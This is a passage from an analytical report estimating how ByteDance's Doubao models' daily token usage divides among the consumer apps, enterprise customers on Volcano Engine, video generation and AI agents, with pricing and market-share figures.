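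The next national figure makes the 86% share look doubtful. China was processing more than 500 trillion tokens a day as of June 2026, according to 人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026). Doubao's 180 trillion in June would be 36% of that. If both shares were right, ByteDance's share would have fallen from 86% to 36% in three months, while its own usage grew by half.

Subtracting Doubao's tokens from China's daily total leaves 20 trillion a day for the rest of the country in March and 320 trillion in June. Usage outside Doubao would have had to grow 16-fold in three months, doubling about every three weeks.

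Some of that growth may be real. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports that Tencent's Hunyuan 3 model recorded 68 times as many token calls as its predecessor in its first week. In a report carried by 华尔街见闻's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, the state broadcaster CCTV linked the rising demand for computing to agents, which read and search repeatedly during a single task. Agents run on many companies' models, so usage of other developers' models could well have grown faster than usage of ByteDance's in the spring.

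A change in what the government counts is much more plausible than a 16-fold increase across all of them. Yang notes that many Chinese companies run models on their own equipment, which public rankings don't cover. If officials had added these systems between March and June, the total would have jumped even if AI use hadn't grown. The March figure may also describe an earlier period than Volcano Engine's figure. Doubao usage doubled that winter, so a national average from February would include much less Doubao usage than a count from the end of March.

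If the rest of the country instead grew at the same rate as Doubao, it would have used about 213 trillion tokens a day in March. The national total for March, counted the way officials counted in June, would have been about 333 trillion. Doubao's share would have been 36% in both months, and the official count of 140 trillion would have missed more than half of the country's usage. No published evidence shows that this happened, but it doesn't require implausibly fast growth. On present evidence, 36% is the better estimate of Doubao's share, though it assumes that the June count includes all of ByteDance's tokens.

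Publication dates can also mislead. TechNode published the 140 trillion figure for China on 20 July 2026, four weeks after Volcano Engine announced 180 trillion for Doubao. Comparing the two by publication date would suggest that Doubao processed more tokens than the whole country. In November, 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) presented 500 trillion as the latest data, but officials had given the same number for June, so it doesn't show that usage stood still over the summer and autumn.

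## The consumer load from the Doubao chatbot and ByteDance's other apps

Volcano Engine does not publish what share of its daily token count comes from ByteDance's own apps, so outsiders have to estimate the consumer load from the number of users, how often they open the apps and how many tokens a typical request takes.

### How many people use the Doubao app

A monthly user opens an app at least once in a month, and a daily user opens it on a given day. Daily users are the better guide to daily load because monthly counts include people who open the app only once, but the most regular series, from the Chinese research firm QuestMobile, is monthly.

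In August 2025 the Doubao app had 157 million monthly users, up 6.6% from July, while the DeepSeek chatbot fell 4% to 143 million, according to QuestMobile figures reported by Chow in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*. These changes imply that Doubao had about 147 million users in July and DeepSeek about 149 million, so Doubao seems to have taken the monthly lead in August, although the word "still" in the headline implies that it was already ahead.

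KrASIA's *Doubao tops China’s AI app rankings* (2025) reports that Doubao had 155 million weekly users in December, nearly twice DeepSeek's total. The app had almost certainly grown since August, when its monthly count was similar, because a weekly count is normally well below a monthly one. Daily users passed 100 million in December. ByteDance had spent less on marketing Doubao than on any of its other apps that reached 100 million daily users, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance’s Doubao App Surpasses 100 Million Daily Active Users* (2025).

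GMT8 Press' *Byte boosts again! Global AI investment continues to rise* puts Doubao's monthly users at 345 million in March 2026, more than twice as many as the previous August. The article is a translation and mistakenly calls the chatbot "Douyin", the name of ByteDance's video app. A headline on the Chinese technology site DoNews gives QuestMobile's count for March as 340 million. TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) reports 382 million for May and a further 13.78 million in June, for a total of about 396 million.

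LatePost put Doubao's daily users at more than 200 million in the first half of 2026, 凤凰网科技 reported. About half of its monthly users therefore used it on any given day.

Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September 2026, the latest month available, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). That is about 6% more than in June, but the average user opened the app 72.0 times in September and spent 132.5 minutes in it, down 6.1% and 7.8% from the previous quarter. If those declines are measured from June, total uses fell by about 1% over the summer and total time by about 2%. Any growth in the app's token use since June would then have to come from more tokens per request.

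User growth also explains only part of the earlier rise in tokens. Between December 2025 and June 2026, daily users roughly doubled, while the daily token count rose 3.6-fold. The remaining factor of 1.8 must come from more tokens per user, from ByteDance's other products or from outside companies.

### What raises the number of tokens per user

At the lengths assumed earlier, a short question about boiling an egg takes 520 tokens, most of them in the system prompt. Suppose someone asks Doubao to plan a week in Yunnan for two adults and a child who gets carsick. The question has 60 tokens and the answer 800, but the model first writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning about routes and driving times. If it also searches the web and reads five pages of 2,000 tokens each, the input grows by 10,000 tokens. These lengths are invented but realistic enough to show the scale.

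| Request | Input | Reasoning | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg question | 320 | 0 | 200 | 520 |
| Travel plan, short reasoning | 360 | 280 | 800 | 1,440 |
| Travel plan, long reasoning | 360 | 4,000 | 800 | 5,160 |
| Travel plan, long reasoning and web search | 10,360 | 4,000 | 800 | 15,160 |

The travel plan with long reasoning uses ten times as many tokens as the egg question, and 24 times as many output tokens. Adding the web search raises total tokens to 29 times the egg question's. But the search results are input, so the chips can process them together in prefill, which takes much less time than generating the same number of tokens.

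The row for short reasoning applies the 77.5% cut in output that Volcano Engine measured for the low setting of Doubao 1.6. Thinking time fell by 84.6%, according to datayuan. ByteDance can therefore change the app's load considerably through a setting that most users never notice.

Even occasional reasoning can greatly increase total token use. Volcano Engine found that its deep-thinking mode improved results by 31% on average, but customers used it only 18% of the time because it was slower and cost more. If 18% of the app's requests were travel plans with long reasoning and the rest were egg questions, the average would be about 1,355 tokens per request, and the travel plans would account for more than two-thirds of all tokens. App users don't pay by the token, so they have less reason than companies to avoid the mode.

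Long conversations also add tokens, because the app sends the earlier messages again with each new question. Ten short questions in one conversation use 15,100 tokens, but 30 use 111,300, more than seven times as many. Caching greatly reduces the computing needed for much of this repetition, and an app can also drop or shorten old messages.

Photos also use tokens, and video calls, which ByteDance added to the app in May 2025, could use far more. If the app sent the model one frame a second at StepFun's rate of 400 tokens per image, a five-minute call would use 120,000 tokens for the images alone, as many as 230 egg questions would use. Both rates are assumptions, and ByteDance's may be much lower.

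In April 2026, ByteDance introduced Seeduplex, a voice-call model that can listen while it speaks. It probably has to process incoming sound throughout the call, including the pauses, whereas an older system could wait until the user finished a sentence.

### ByteDance's other products

Douyin has the most users of any ByteDance app in China, with 1.03 billion in September 2026 by QuestMobile's count. Ordinary questions typed into Douyin would add little to the load. If each user made one request of about 500 tokens a day, the total would be about half a trillion tokens, or 1% of the daily count in December 2025. Using the models to analyze videos could require many more tokens, since each video contains many images. No published figure shows how much of this ByteDance does.

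ByteDance's models also reach users through its video editor CapCut, known in China as Jianying. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes how ByteDance added the video generator Seedance 2.0 to CapCut in markets including Southeast Asia, Latin America, Japan and the United States. Only paying users get it, so CapCut's hundreds of millions of users are a poor measure of the load, but each clip takes far more computing than a text answer.

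ByteDance also sells an office suite, called Feishu in China and Lark abroad. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff in August 2026 that more than 90% of new Feishu customers also bought its AI products, according to 财经天下's *张一鸣罕见现身，字节要干把大的* (2026). This figure covers only new customers and measures purchases, not use. Feishu's requests count as consumer load because they come from a ByteDance product, even though office workers make them and their employers pay.

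The boundary became less clear on 30 July 2026, when ByteDance merged the Feishu and Doubao product teams and put Feishu's sales staff in the same organisation as Volcano Engine.

Doubao Work, the office assistant launched that August, had passed 8 million daily users by November, according to ByteDance figures reported in *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (李, 2026). QuestMobile counted 19.3 million monthly users across all devices in October, ranking it third among office assistants, behind Alibaba's Qwen product and WorkBuddy (界面新闻, *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一*, 2026). The Doubao app has at least 25 times as many daily users. An office assistant can take dozens of steps on a single task, so a Doubao Work user could possibly use 25 times as many tokens as a Doubao app user, but some of Doubao Work's tokens go through other developers' models.

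### How much of the total is ByteDance's own use

The best evidence for 2025 is still the 证券时报 figure of roughly 2.6 trillion tokens a day that Volcano Engine handled on China's public clouds. Linear interpolation between the announced daily counts for the Doubao models gives an average of about 23 trillion a day for the year. If the public-cloud figure covers all outside customers and none of ByteDance's own apps, those customers generated only about a ninth of the tokens. ByteDance's own use would have made up the rest, around 20 trillion a day.

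The Doubao chatbot seems unlikely to have generated most of the 180 trillion daily tokens announced for June. QuestMobile's September 2026 figures imply about a billion uses of the app a day, or roughly five per daily user. If each use were a ten-question conversation of 15,100 tokens, the app would need about 15 trillion tokens a day, or 8% of the June total. The result is almost the same if each use is one travel plan with long reasoning and a web search. Both assumptions probably overstate the tokens per use, because the average use lasts less than two minutes. For the app to generate half of the June total, each use would have to average about 90,000 tokens.

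LatePost's cost estimate allows for a larger share. According to GMT8 Press (2026), LatePost used Volcano Engine's public prices, the models' profit margin and users' habits to estimate that the app's computing cost tens of millions of yuan a day in May 2026. At an assumed cost of 1 yuan per million tokens, 20 million to 90 million yuan would pay for 20 trillion to 90 trillion tokens, or 13% to 60% of the roughly 150 trillion that the Doubao models were then processing each day. The lower end fits the usage figures much better.

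If each of Doubao's 100 million daily users in December 2025 used the app five times a day, at 15,100 tokens per use, the total would be 7.5 trillion tokens, or 15% of the daily count. Outside customers account for another ninth, which leaves almost three-quarters unexplained. People may use the app more heavily than these examples assume, especially for photos and calls. Some of the gap may also come from video generation and work inside Douyin or other products, including work that no user asked for. The public-cloud figure may also miss a good deal of outside use. The published figures don't show how much of the gap each of these explains.

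The balance may also have shifted since then. GMT8 Press reported in June 2026 that ByteDance was moving AI resources from consumer products, such as Doubao, to products for companies.

### The Spring Festival Gala and peak load

On 16 February 2026, Volcano Engine was the AI cloud partner for the Spring Festival Gala, the Lunar New Year's Eve variety show that is China's most-watched television broadcast. Throughout the evening, the hosts encouraged viewers to open the Doubao app and generate greetings or festive profile pictures, according to Cheng's *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza*. The AI visuals on stage were separate from these viewer requests. Engineers had made at least one of them, an animated ink painting of horses, before the show, while the digital avatars in a dance act may have been rendered live.

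ByteDance reported 1.9 billion AI interactions, including more than 100 million greetings and 50 million pictures. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* gives this as the total for the broadcast, which lasted almost five hours, while Cheng gives it as the total for all of New Year's Eve. That averages about 106,000 interactions a second over five hours, or 22,000 over a full day.

During the Spring Festival Gala, the load peaked at 63.3 billion tokens a minute, just after a host invited viewers to join a second round. An AI-generated summary in Caixin's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026) gives the time as 9:46 p.m., but it also dates the gala a week too early.

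Volcano Engine had plenty of experience with gala traffic, but of a kind that needed much less computing. In 2021 it supported 70.3 billion interactions with red packets on Douyin, which are small gifts of money that viewers try to claim on their phones, according to EqualOcean's *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner*. A Volcano Engine executive quoted by Cheng estimated that an AI picture needs about ten units of computing power and a red packet less than one ten-thousandth of a unit. By that estimate, the 50 million pictures of 2026 required at least 70 times as much computing as the red packet interactions of 2021.

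ByteDance's figures for the evening don't include how many servers it set aside or how many requests failed or had to wait, so we can't tell from them how close the system came to its limit. To stay within its limit, a company can postpone training and other non-urgent work, switch to a smaller model or let requests queue for a few seconds. It can also limit what people ask for, for example by offering festive profile pictures in a set style, which are more predictable to process than open requests.

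EqualOcean gives a daily average of 63 trillion tokens shortly before the gala, or about 44 billion a minute. The gala's busiest minute was only about 45% above that average, assuming both figures cover the same models. Offices had closed for the holiday, which probably freed some capacity. Six weeks later, at the end of March, the Doubao models were averaging more than 120 trillion tokens a day, or 83 billion a minute. ByteDance then needed more capacity for an average minute than for the gala's busiest minute, so the gala can have brought chip purchases forward by a few weeks at most.

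The gala still shows why planning for average demand is not enough. A chatbot can't prepare its answers in advance, and people expect a reply within seconds. Chips that could process 50 billion tokens a minute would have easily covered the winter average, but in the gala's busiest minute they would have fallen 13 billion tokens short, about a fifth of the load. If demand had stayed that high, the backlog would have grown by another 13 billion tokens every minute.

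The same problem occurs every day on a smaller scale, because people sleep. If users made all their requests evenly over 16 waking hours, the load in those hours would be 1.5 times the daily average. For 50 trillion tokens a day, the average is about 35 billion a minute, but ByteDance would need capacity for 52 billion, plus a reserve for breakdowns and busy evenings. On average, a third of that capacity would be idle. Requests from other time zones and companies' overnight jobs would use some of it, and ByteDance can also train models on the idle chips.

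## The enterprise load sold through Volcano Engine

Companies use Doubao models by connecting their software to Ark, the platform where Volcano Engine sells its models, and paying for the tokens in each request. Doubao 2.1 Pro, the main language model since June 2026, costs 6 yuan per million tokens for new input, 1.2 yuan for cache hits and 30 yuan for output.

The ten-question conversation from the earlier example, with 13,100 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, would cost a retailer's automated help desk about 0.14 yuan without caching. If the system could reuse everything it had already processed, only 500 input tokens would be new, and the cost would fall to about 0.08 yuan, or about 78,000 yuan for a million such conversations. 张 reports that a Turbo version of the model has similar abilities at half the price.

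Regular customers can pay less than the list price. Cheng Zi's *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market* describes a savings plan that pools a customer's use of different models, so a company that has earned a volume discount on text can apply it to its first experiments with video.

### What companies use the models for

The market research firm IDC tracks model sales on China's public clouds, where customers share a cloud company's servers instead of running their own. For 2025, it lists the main buyers as internet companies (in games, entertainment and education), office software firms, consumer brands, and makers of devices such as cars, phones and smart glasses. They use the models for role-playing characters, short dramas, marketing, search, data analysis and document processing.

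WPS, a Chinese office software suite and Volcano Engine customer, found Doubao 2.1 Pro reliable for making presentations and tables, according to 张. Volcano Engine also sells to producers of short dramas, which are serials that people watch on their phones. 王 (2026) reports in *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔* that these producers use ByteDance's video model for scenery, complicated transitions, and medium and long shots that don't need precise lip movements. Filming that used to take days now takes a few hours of adjusting prompts.

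Token volumes for named customers are hard to find, but IDC gives two anonymous examples from the wider market. An investment firm used 2 million tokens to summarize several dozen contracts, and an education company used as many as 200 billion tokens a day in its busiest period. At the market's average price in 2025, about 1.6 yuan per million tokens, summarizing the contracts would have cost around 3 yuan, and the education company's usage would have cost about 320,000 yuan a day at its peak.

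Volcano Engine more often reports how widely its models are used. They were in about 300 million devices in December 2024, and requests from devices had grown 100-fold in half a year, according to *火山引擎FORCE总结及API收入预期* (熊, 2024). 证券时报 reported that by June 2026 the models were in over 700 million devices, including more than 7 million cars, and that over 80% of China's systemically important banks used them. These figures can't be converted into token counts, because a phone counts even if its owner never opens the assistant.

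The car industry is one of the few with a separate sales estimate. Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026) cites IDC's figure of 710 million yuan for AI systems in Chinese car cockpits in the first half of 2026. Volcano Engine had a 45% share, or about 320 million yuan.

### Customers that use a trillion tokens

By the end of 2025, 100 companies had each used more than a trillion tokens on Volcano Engine. The number rose to 140 by early April 2026 and to more than 200 by June.

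The three figures may not measure the same thing. China Daily describes the first two as cumulative, meaning they include everything a company has used since it became a customer. 证券时报 describes the June figure as annual use, but compares it with the same 100 companies at the end of 2025.

The difference is small for the end of 2025. IDC counted 114 trillion tokens used on China's public clouds in 2024 and 1,944 trillion in 2025, so about 94% of the two-year total came in the second year. Most customers that had passed a trillion tokens by the end of 2025 had probably used nearly all of them in the previous 12 months.

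The meaning of "annual" in June matters more. If it refers to the previous 12 months, the number of large customers did double, because an annual threshold is at least as hard to reach as a cumulative one. If Volcano Engine extrapolated recent use to a full year, a company could qualify after one month of about 83 billion tokens, and the doubling would be exaggerated.

A trillion tokens is also a modest purchase for a bank or a phone maker, at about 1.6 million yuan at the average price in 2025. Spread over a year, it is 2.7 billion tokens a day, so two hundred customers exactly at the threshold would together use 0.55 trillion a day, or 0.3% of the Doubao total for June. Some certainly use much more, but the milestone is still better evidence that large companies are adopting the models than that they account for much of the load.

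### Volcano Engine's market share

Volcano Engine handled 49.2% of the tokens on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025 and 49.5% over the full year. Cheng Zi writes that it "widened its lead" in the second half, as more competitors entered the market.

Volcano Engine's lead over Alibaba, the second-largest supplier, was about 22 percentage points in both the first half and the full year. Alibaba had 27% of the market in the first half, according to Yicai Global (2025), and 28% for the year, according to 钛媒体's *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实*. Volcano Engine held half of a market that grew 17-fold in a year, which is impressive, but it didn't widen its lead.

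IDC's headline ranking for the first half of 2026 used revenue instead of tokens. Volcano Engine came first with 45.1% of revenue across all types of model, 钛媒体 reports. In language models alone, it had 10.2%, behind Alibaba (46.6%) and the AI developer Zhipu (10.6%), according to 华尔街见闻's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%，位居第一* (2026). 钛媒体 estimates that about 89% of Volcano Engine's model revenue came from video and other non-language products.

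Revenue shares are a poor substitute for token shares, because video costs far more per token than text. The company PPIO ranked sixth by language-model revenue, but by September 2026 it was processing over 3.4 trillion tokens a day, according to 金融界's *中国MaaS市场2026年上半年规模106.3亿元，同比增长889.4%* (2026). That is more than Volcano Engine's average for outside customers in 2025. Volcano Engine's token share in 2026 is therefore uncertain, and the 49.5% share that 证券时报 cited in June 2026 is for 2025.

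### How the load divides

The earlier estimate that outside companies generated about a ninth of the Doubao models' tokens in 2025 depends on what IDC excludes from its count. According to Cheng Zi, it excludes ByteDance's own AI apps, including Doubao and Jimeng, and the tokens that Douyin and Feishu use internally. The count therefore separates the enterprise load from the consumer load fairly cleanly. IDC also excludes models that companies run on their own equipment, but those don't use ByteDance's chips.

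The table compares Volcano Engine's part of the public-cloud token total with all Doubao tokens at several dates. Its Volcano Engine figures for December 2024 and the end of 2025 are based on an assumed market share of about half. For 2026 the table shows only the maximum, which counts every token sold on China's public clouds as Volcano Engine's.

| Period | All public clouds in China, tokens per day | Volcano Engine's part | All Doubao models | Outside share |
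|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0.95 trillion | About 0.5 trillion | Over 4 trillion | About 12% |
| Average for 2025 | 5.3 trillion | 2.6 trillion | About 23 trillion | About 11% |
| End of December 2025 | 9.6 trillion | About 4.8 trillion | 50 to 60 trillion | 8% to 10% |
| First half of 2026 | 15.8 trillion | At most 15.8 trillion | About 120 trillion | At most 13% |

The true share could be higher because IDC counts only the Chinese market, while the Doubao total appears to include use abroad, some of it presumably by outside companies.

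The two counts may also treat cached input differently. If Volcano Engine includes it and IDC does not, the estimate is too low. For example, if half of the tokens that outside companies used in 2025 were cached, their real use would have been 5.3 trillion a day, or 23% of the total.

Volcano Engine also sells other developers' models, so some of the roughly 962 trillion tokens that IDC's figures attribute to it for 2025 never went through a Doubao model. Counting those tokens toward Doubao would overstate its usage.

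The enterprise load in 2025 was probably between a tenth and a quarter of all Doubao tokens. Outside companies could have accounted for half only if IDC missed more than three-quarters of their use. Heavy caching together with large overseas sales could produce an error of that size, but there is no direct evidence of one.

ByteDance's own use also seems to have been missing from early national totals. According to National Data Administration figures reported by the Fujian provincial government (2026), China processed just over 1 trillion tokens a day at the start of 2025 and 100 trillion a day at the end. The Doubao models alone were processing more than 4 trillion a day when the year began, which is further evidence that officials later widened their count.

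### Was enterprise demand the main driver?

The estimates contradict reports that treat the rise in Doubao tokens mainly as a sign of demand from companies. From December 2024 to December 2025, the Doubao models' daily token use rose by about 46 trillion, while daily use on all of China's public clouds rose by less than 9 trillion. Even if Volcano Engine had won all of those additional public-cloud tokens, they would explain only 19% of the Doubao increase. If it had won half, they would explain about 9%.

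Demand from companies grew about tenfold over that year. But total Doubao usage grew 12.5-fold, so usage from ByteDance's own products grew at least as quickly, from a much higher level.

The table's maximum of 13% suggests this was still true in the first half of 2026, though overseas sales and caching could also raise that figure.

IDC itself expected much faster growth. In May 2026 it forecast that companies would use 40,000 trillion tokens on public clouds over the year, about 20 times the total for 2025. According to 金融界, they used 2,857.9 trillion in the first half. That is 5.3 times as many as a year earlier but only 7% of the forecast. Reaching the forecast would require 13 times as many tokens in the second half as in the first.

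News reports made this forecast harder to interpret by applying it to the whole country. CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026) gives it as China's total and reports in the same summary that the country was already using 140 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, China would pass 40,000 trillion in less than ten months even without growth, so the two figures describe markets of very different sizes.

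The enterprise load may still matter more for chips than its share of tokens suggests. Outside companies buy a lot of video, which takes more computing per token than ordinary text, and they expect reliable service. When Seedance 2.0 came out in February 2026, some users waited hours for a clip just over ten seconds long. Volcano Engine responded by prioritizing companies with contracts, according to 王. These customers can make ByteDance reserve or buy capacity even if they add little to the daily token count.

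### Prices from 2024 to 2026

Volcano Engine began selling the Doubao models in May 2024 at prices 99.3% below the industry norm, according to Cheng Zi. Competitors soon cut their prices to similar levels.

Volcano Engine has since raised prices for customers who want its best language model. Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 7.5 times as much for new input, and 3.75 times as much for output, as Doubao 1.6 did a year earlier for shorter inputs. The Turbo version costs half as much as Pro, but still considerably more than Doubao 1.6 did.

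Caching offsets only part of the increase. If 1% of the tokens in coding and agent work are output, Doubao 1.6 would have cost at most 0.87 yuan per million tokens at its short-input prices, even without a discount for cached input. Doubao 2.1 Pro averages 1.96 yuan, more than twice as much, though it is much more capable and so may need fewer attempts to finish a task.

Cheng Zi reports that some suppliers raised prices during the computing shortages of 2026 and that Volcano Engine said it would not. The higher price of Doubao 2.1 Pro is consistent with that statement, because a company can keep its existing prices and charge more for each new model.

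Average prices across the market moved similarly, falling from about 2.0 yuan per million tokens in the first half of 2025 to 1.4 yuan in the second half, then rising to 3.7 yuan in the first half of 2026, based on IDC's figures for revenue and token use. Video accounts for much of the latest rise. Seedance 2.0 charges 46 yuan per million tokens to generate a clip from scratch, and 钛媒体 estimates that video brought in about a third of the market's revenue from roughly 3% to 4% of its tokens.

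The average price of language tokens appears to have risen in the first half of 2026, although 钛媒体 also writes that the price war in text models continued. Language models brought in 47% of the market's revenue in that period, or about 5 billion yuan. Even if every token sold had been a language token, the average price would have been about 1.75 yuan per million, above the 1.4 yuan for all types of model in the previous half-year. Suppliers may have kept cutting the prices of individual models while customers moved to more expensive ones.

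### How far low prices created the volume

The first price cut was probably an important reason companies began using more tokens. By December 2024, they were using almost ten times as many on China's public clouds as they had in June, 扬帆出海 reports. A company can easily approve a help desk that costs a few thousand yuan a month, but it may never take one that costs 100 times as much past a trial. But better models also came out in those months, so the whole increase can't be credited to price.

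Growth in 2026 is much harder to explain by low prices. Companies used 5.3 times as many tokens in the first half as a year earlier, even though the average price rose by 86%. They were evidently willing to pay more for models that could write working software or produce usable video.

Cost was also a secondary concern in IDC's survey of what holds companies back from using large models. Cost-effectiveness came fifth, after performance, security and legal compliance, the quality of answers, and whether a model was available on the company's AI platform. Yet IDC also found that price had almost always come first when buyers chose a supplier over the previous two years. The two findings are consistent if companies first decide whether a model can do the job and then compare suppliers' prices.

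Lower prices may therefore have helped Volcano Engine win customers from competitors, although its price advantage in 2025 was moderate. Volcano Engine had 49.5% of the tokens and roughly 40% to 45% of the revenue, so its customers paid about a sixth to a third less per token than other suppliers' customers. Some of that difference may come from what Volcano Engine's customers bought rather than from lower prices for the same work.

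Volcano Engine also encouraged volume directly through its sales policy. According to Cheng Zi, it made token use a central business target and gave sales staff several times as much credit for model services as for traditional cloud services of the same value. Salespeople therefore had good reason to persuade existing cloud customers to try a model, even if the first contract earned very little.

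Lower prices also depended partly on ByteDance's own apps. Its engineers reduced the cost of inference by reusing earlier work and by running prefill and decode on different chips suited to each. These systems are expensive to build and maintain, so they pay off best when the load is large. Tan Dai gave the example that raising server utilization by one percentage point is worth 100 times as much across a million servers as across 10,000. The Doubao app and Douyin help provide that scale, although IDC counts none of their tokens.

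People who use those apps don't pay Volcano Engine's prices, so cutting them gives these users no direct reason to use more tokens. If outside companies accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of the load in 2025, low token prices can have directly created at most that share. ByteDance's lower costs may have had a wider effect by making it affordable to offer free chatbots, longer reasoning and AI features in its other products.

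## Why video generation and AI agents use so many tokens

Daily usage rose to 120 trillion tokens in early 2026, which Tan Dai attributed mainly to AI video and AI agents. Both use far more tokens than a chatbot that answers questions. Every frame of video adds tokens, while an agent writes fairly little but reads the same material over and over.

### How Volcano Engine counts video tokens

Seedance is ByteDance's family of video models. A customer describes a scene in words, or supplies pictures, sound or existing footage, and the model generates a clip with matching sound. Seedance 2.0 came out in February 2026 and Seedance 2.5 on 31 July.

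Volcano Engine charges for Seedance by the token and works out the number from the clip's size and length. Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared*, a guide from a company that sells access to the model, gives the formula:

tokens = (input video seconds + output video seconds) × width × height × frames per second ÷ 1,024

Width and height are in pixels. Since 1,024 is 32 × 32, the customer pays for one token per 32-by-32-pixel square in every frame. The input seconds matter only if the customer supplies a video.

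The formula matches a figure from Volcano Engine's own website. A 15-second clip takes about 308,880 tokens, TechNode (2026) reports, or 20,592 per second. A picture of 1248 × 704 pixels at 24 frames a second gives exactly that number. For a 10-second clip of the same size:

10 × 1248 × 704 × 24 ÷ 1,024 = 205,920 tokens

That is about as many tokens as 400 egg questions use, and it costs about 9.5 yuan at the list price of 46 yuan per million tokens.

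Larger pictures use many more tokens. CometAPI, another reseller, lists 854 × 480 and 1280 × 720 pixels as the widescreen sizes for Seedance 2.5. A ten-second video takes about 96,000 tokens at the smaller size and 216,000 at the larger. 证券时报 reported that Volcano Engine added 4K video to Seedance 2.0 in June 2026. A 4K picture has nine times as many pixels as a 1280 × 720 one, so by the same formula a ten-second 4K video would take over 1.9 million tokens.

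Producers also generate much more footage than they use. An AI short drama made with Seedance 2.0 cost about 50,000 yuan, and most of that went to the model, according to *Seedance宇宙，和它的裂痕* (黄 and 樊, 2026). Half that amount would buy about 540 million tokens at the list price, enough for more than seven hours of video.

### How much of the daily count is video

At 20,592 tokens per second of video, 150 million people each making 30 seconds a day would use about 93 trillion tokens, roughly half of the 180 trillion that the Doubao models processed daily in June 2026. According to one estimate in circulation, they would account for all 180 trillion, which would require 40,000 tokens per second. That rate would be about right if each frame had twice as many pixels, or if everyone edited an existing video as long as the new one.

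Even with the arithmetic corrected, this example only illustrates how many tokens video uses. It assumes that 150 million people make videos, a figure nobody has measured. That would be about three-quarters of the Doubao app's daily users, and their 180 trillion tokens would leave none for chats, agents or anything else.

Sales figures imply a much smaller volume. Reports in June put Seedance 2.0's revenue at over 1 billion yuan in one month. If customers had spent 1 billion yuan, all at the lower price of 28 yuan per million tokens for video editing, they would have bought about 36 trillion tokens, or 1.2 trillion a day. That is around 1% of the Doubao total in March. Even this is probably too high, because Tan told 界面新闻 that all the revenue figures in circulation were overstated. People involved in the sales told 黄 and 樊 that the billion yuan was more likely a peak in new annual contracts,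 which customers would use up over the following year. The estimate that video made up 3% to 4% of tokens on China's public clouds gives only about half a trillion a day across all suppliers.

ByteDance's own apps presumably generated more video than outside companies did, especially since few companies could buy Seedance 2.0 before April. But the daily count rose by about 60 trillion tokens in the first quarter. If that count uses the billing formula, half of the increase would be nearly 150 million ten-second clips a day, so video was probably a much smaller cause than Tan suggested. "AI video creation" could also include work by language models, such as writing scripts and analyzing footage, which would add tokens without adding clips.

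### How agents multiply their input

Agents work through tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to fix a broken payment page. The model writes a command to open a file, and other software runs the command and adds the file's contents to the record of the task. The model then reads the whole record before it writes the next command, and does so again after every edit and test.

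Suppose the instructions, the list of tools and the owner's request total 5,000 tokens. At each step the model writes 200 tokens and the tool returns 1,800, so the input grows from 5,000 tokens in the first request to 7,000 in the second and 9,000 in the third. The table adds up all the requests in a task.

| Steps | Total output | Total input | Input already processed | Share of all tokens that could be cache hits |
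|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 140,000 | 117,000 | 82% |
| 20 | 4,000 | 480,000 | 437,000 | 90% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 2,700,000 | 2,597,000 | 96% |

When a task goes from 10 steps to 50, its output grows fivefold and its input grows 19-fold. The 50-step task uses about 180 times as many tokens as the ten-question conversation described earlier, and almost all of them are text the system has already processed.

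The lengths are invented, but the mix of tokens is close to real use. At Doubao 2.1 Pro prices, the 20-step task averages 1.86 yuan per million tokens, and 张 reported 1.96 yuan for coding and agent work.

Caching helps only if the saved work is still available when the next request arrives. The 50-step task costs about 4 yuan if every possible cache hit occurs, and 16.5 yuan if none does. Many agents also shorten the record once it gets long, which slows the growth of the input. But the shortened version is new text, so the system has to process it in full the first time.

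### Coding tools, OpenClaw and Doubao Work

Coding suits agents because software can test the result of each step, so an agent can keep working for hours. In a demonstration that 张 describes, Doubao 2.1 Pro spent nearly 18 hours designing part of a chip and produced 1,303 lines of code. At an assumed 15 tokens per line, the finished code is about 20,000 tokens. If the agent took one step a minute and read 50,000 tokens each time, it would have processed about 54 million tokens.

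Another demonstration used more than 500 agents to build a 3D city, but they made only about 1,000 tool calls in total, or about two each. At the lengths in the table, 500 agents taking two steps each would use about 6 million tokens, little more than two 50-step tasks would. Token use therefore depends much more on the number of steps each agent takes than on the number of agents.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, became popular in China under the nickname "lobster". On 9 March 2026, Volcano Engine launched a hosted version, ArkClaw, which users could open in a web browser without installing anything, according to DoNews. Later that month, CnTechPost reported that Volcano Engine had raised its sales target partly because agents had become popular. Agents like these can also use tokens when nobody is typing. For example, one that checks a mailbox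 every half hour makes at least 48 requests a day. However, ArkClaw works with several models, so the Doubao models don't process all of its tokens.

Doubao Work, an AI agent for office workers, can divide a task into steps, use tools and, with the user's permission, operate other programs on a computer, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*.

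If each of Doubao Work's 8 million daily users gave it one 20-step task a day, they would use about 3.9 trillion tokens a day. With one 50-step task each, they would use about 22 trillion, or 12% of Doubao's daily total for June. Doubao Work could therefore become a large source of token use, but the published daily counts don't include it because they end in June, two months before its launch.

### Why a token is not a fixed amount of computing

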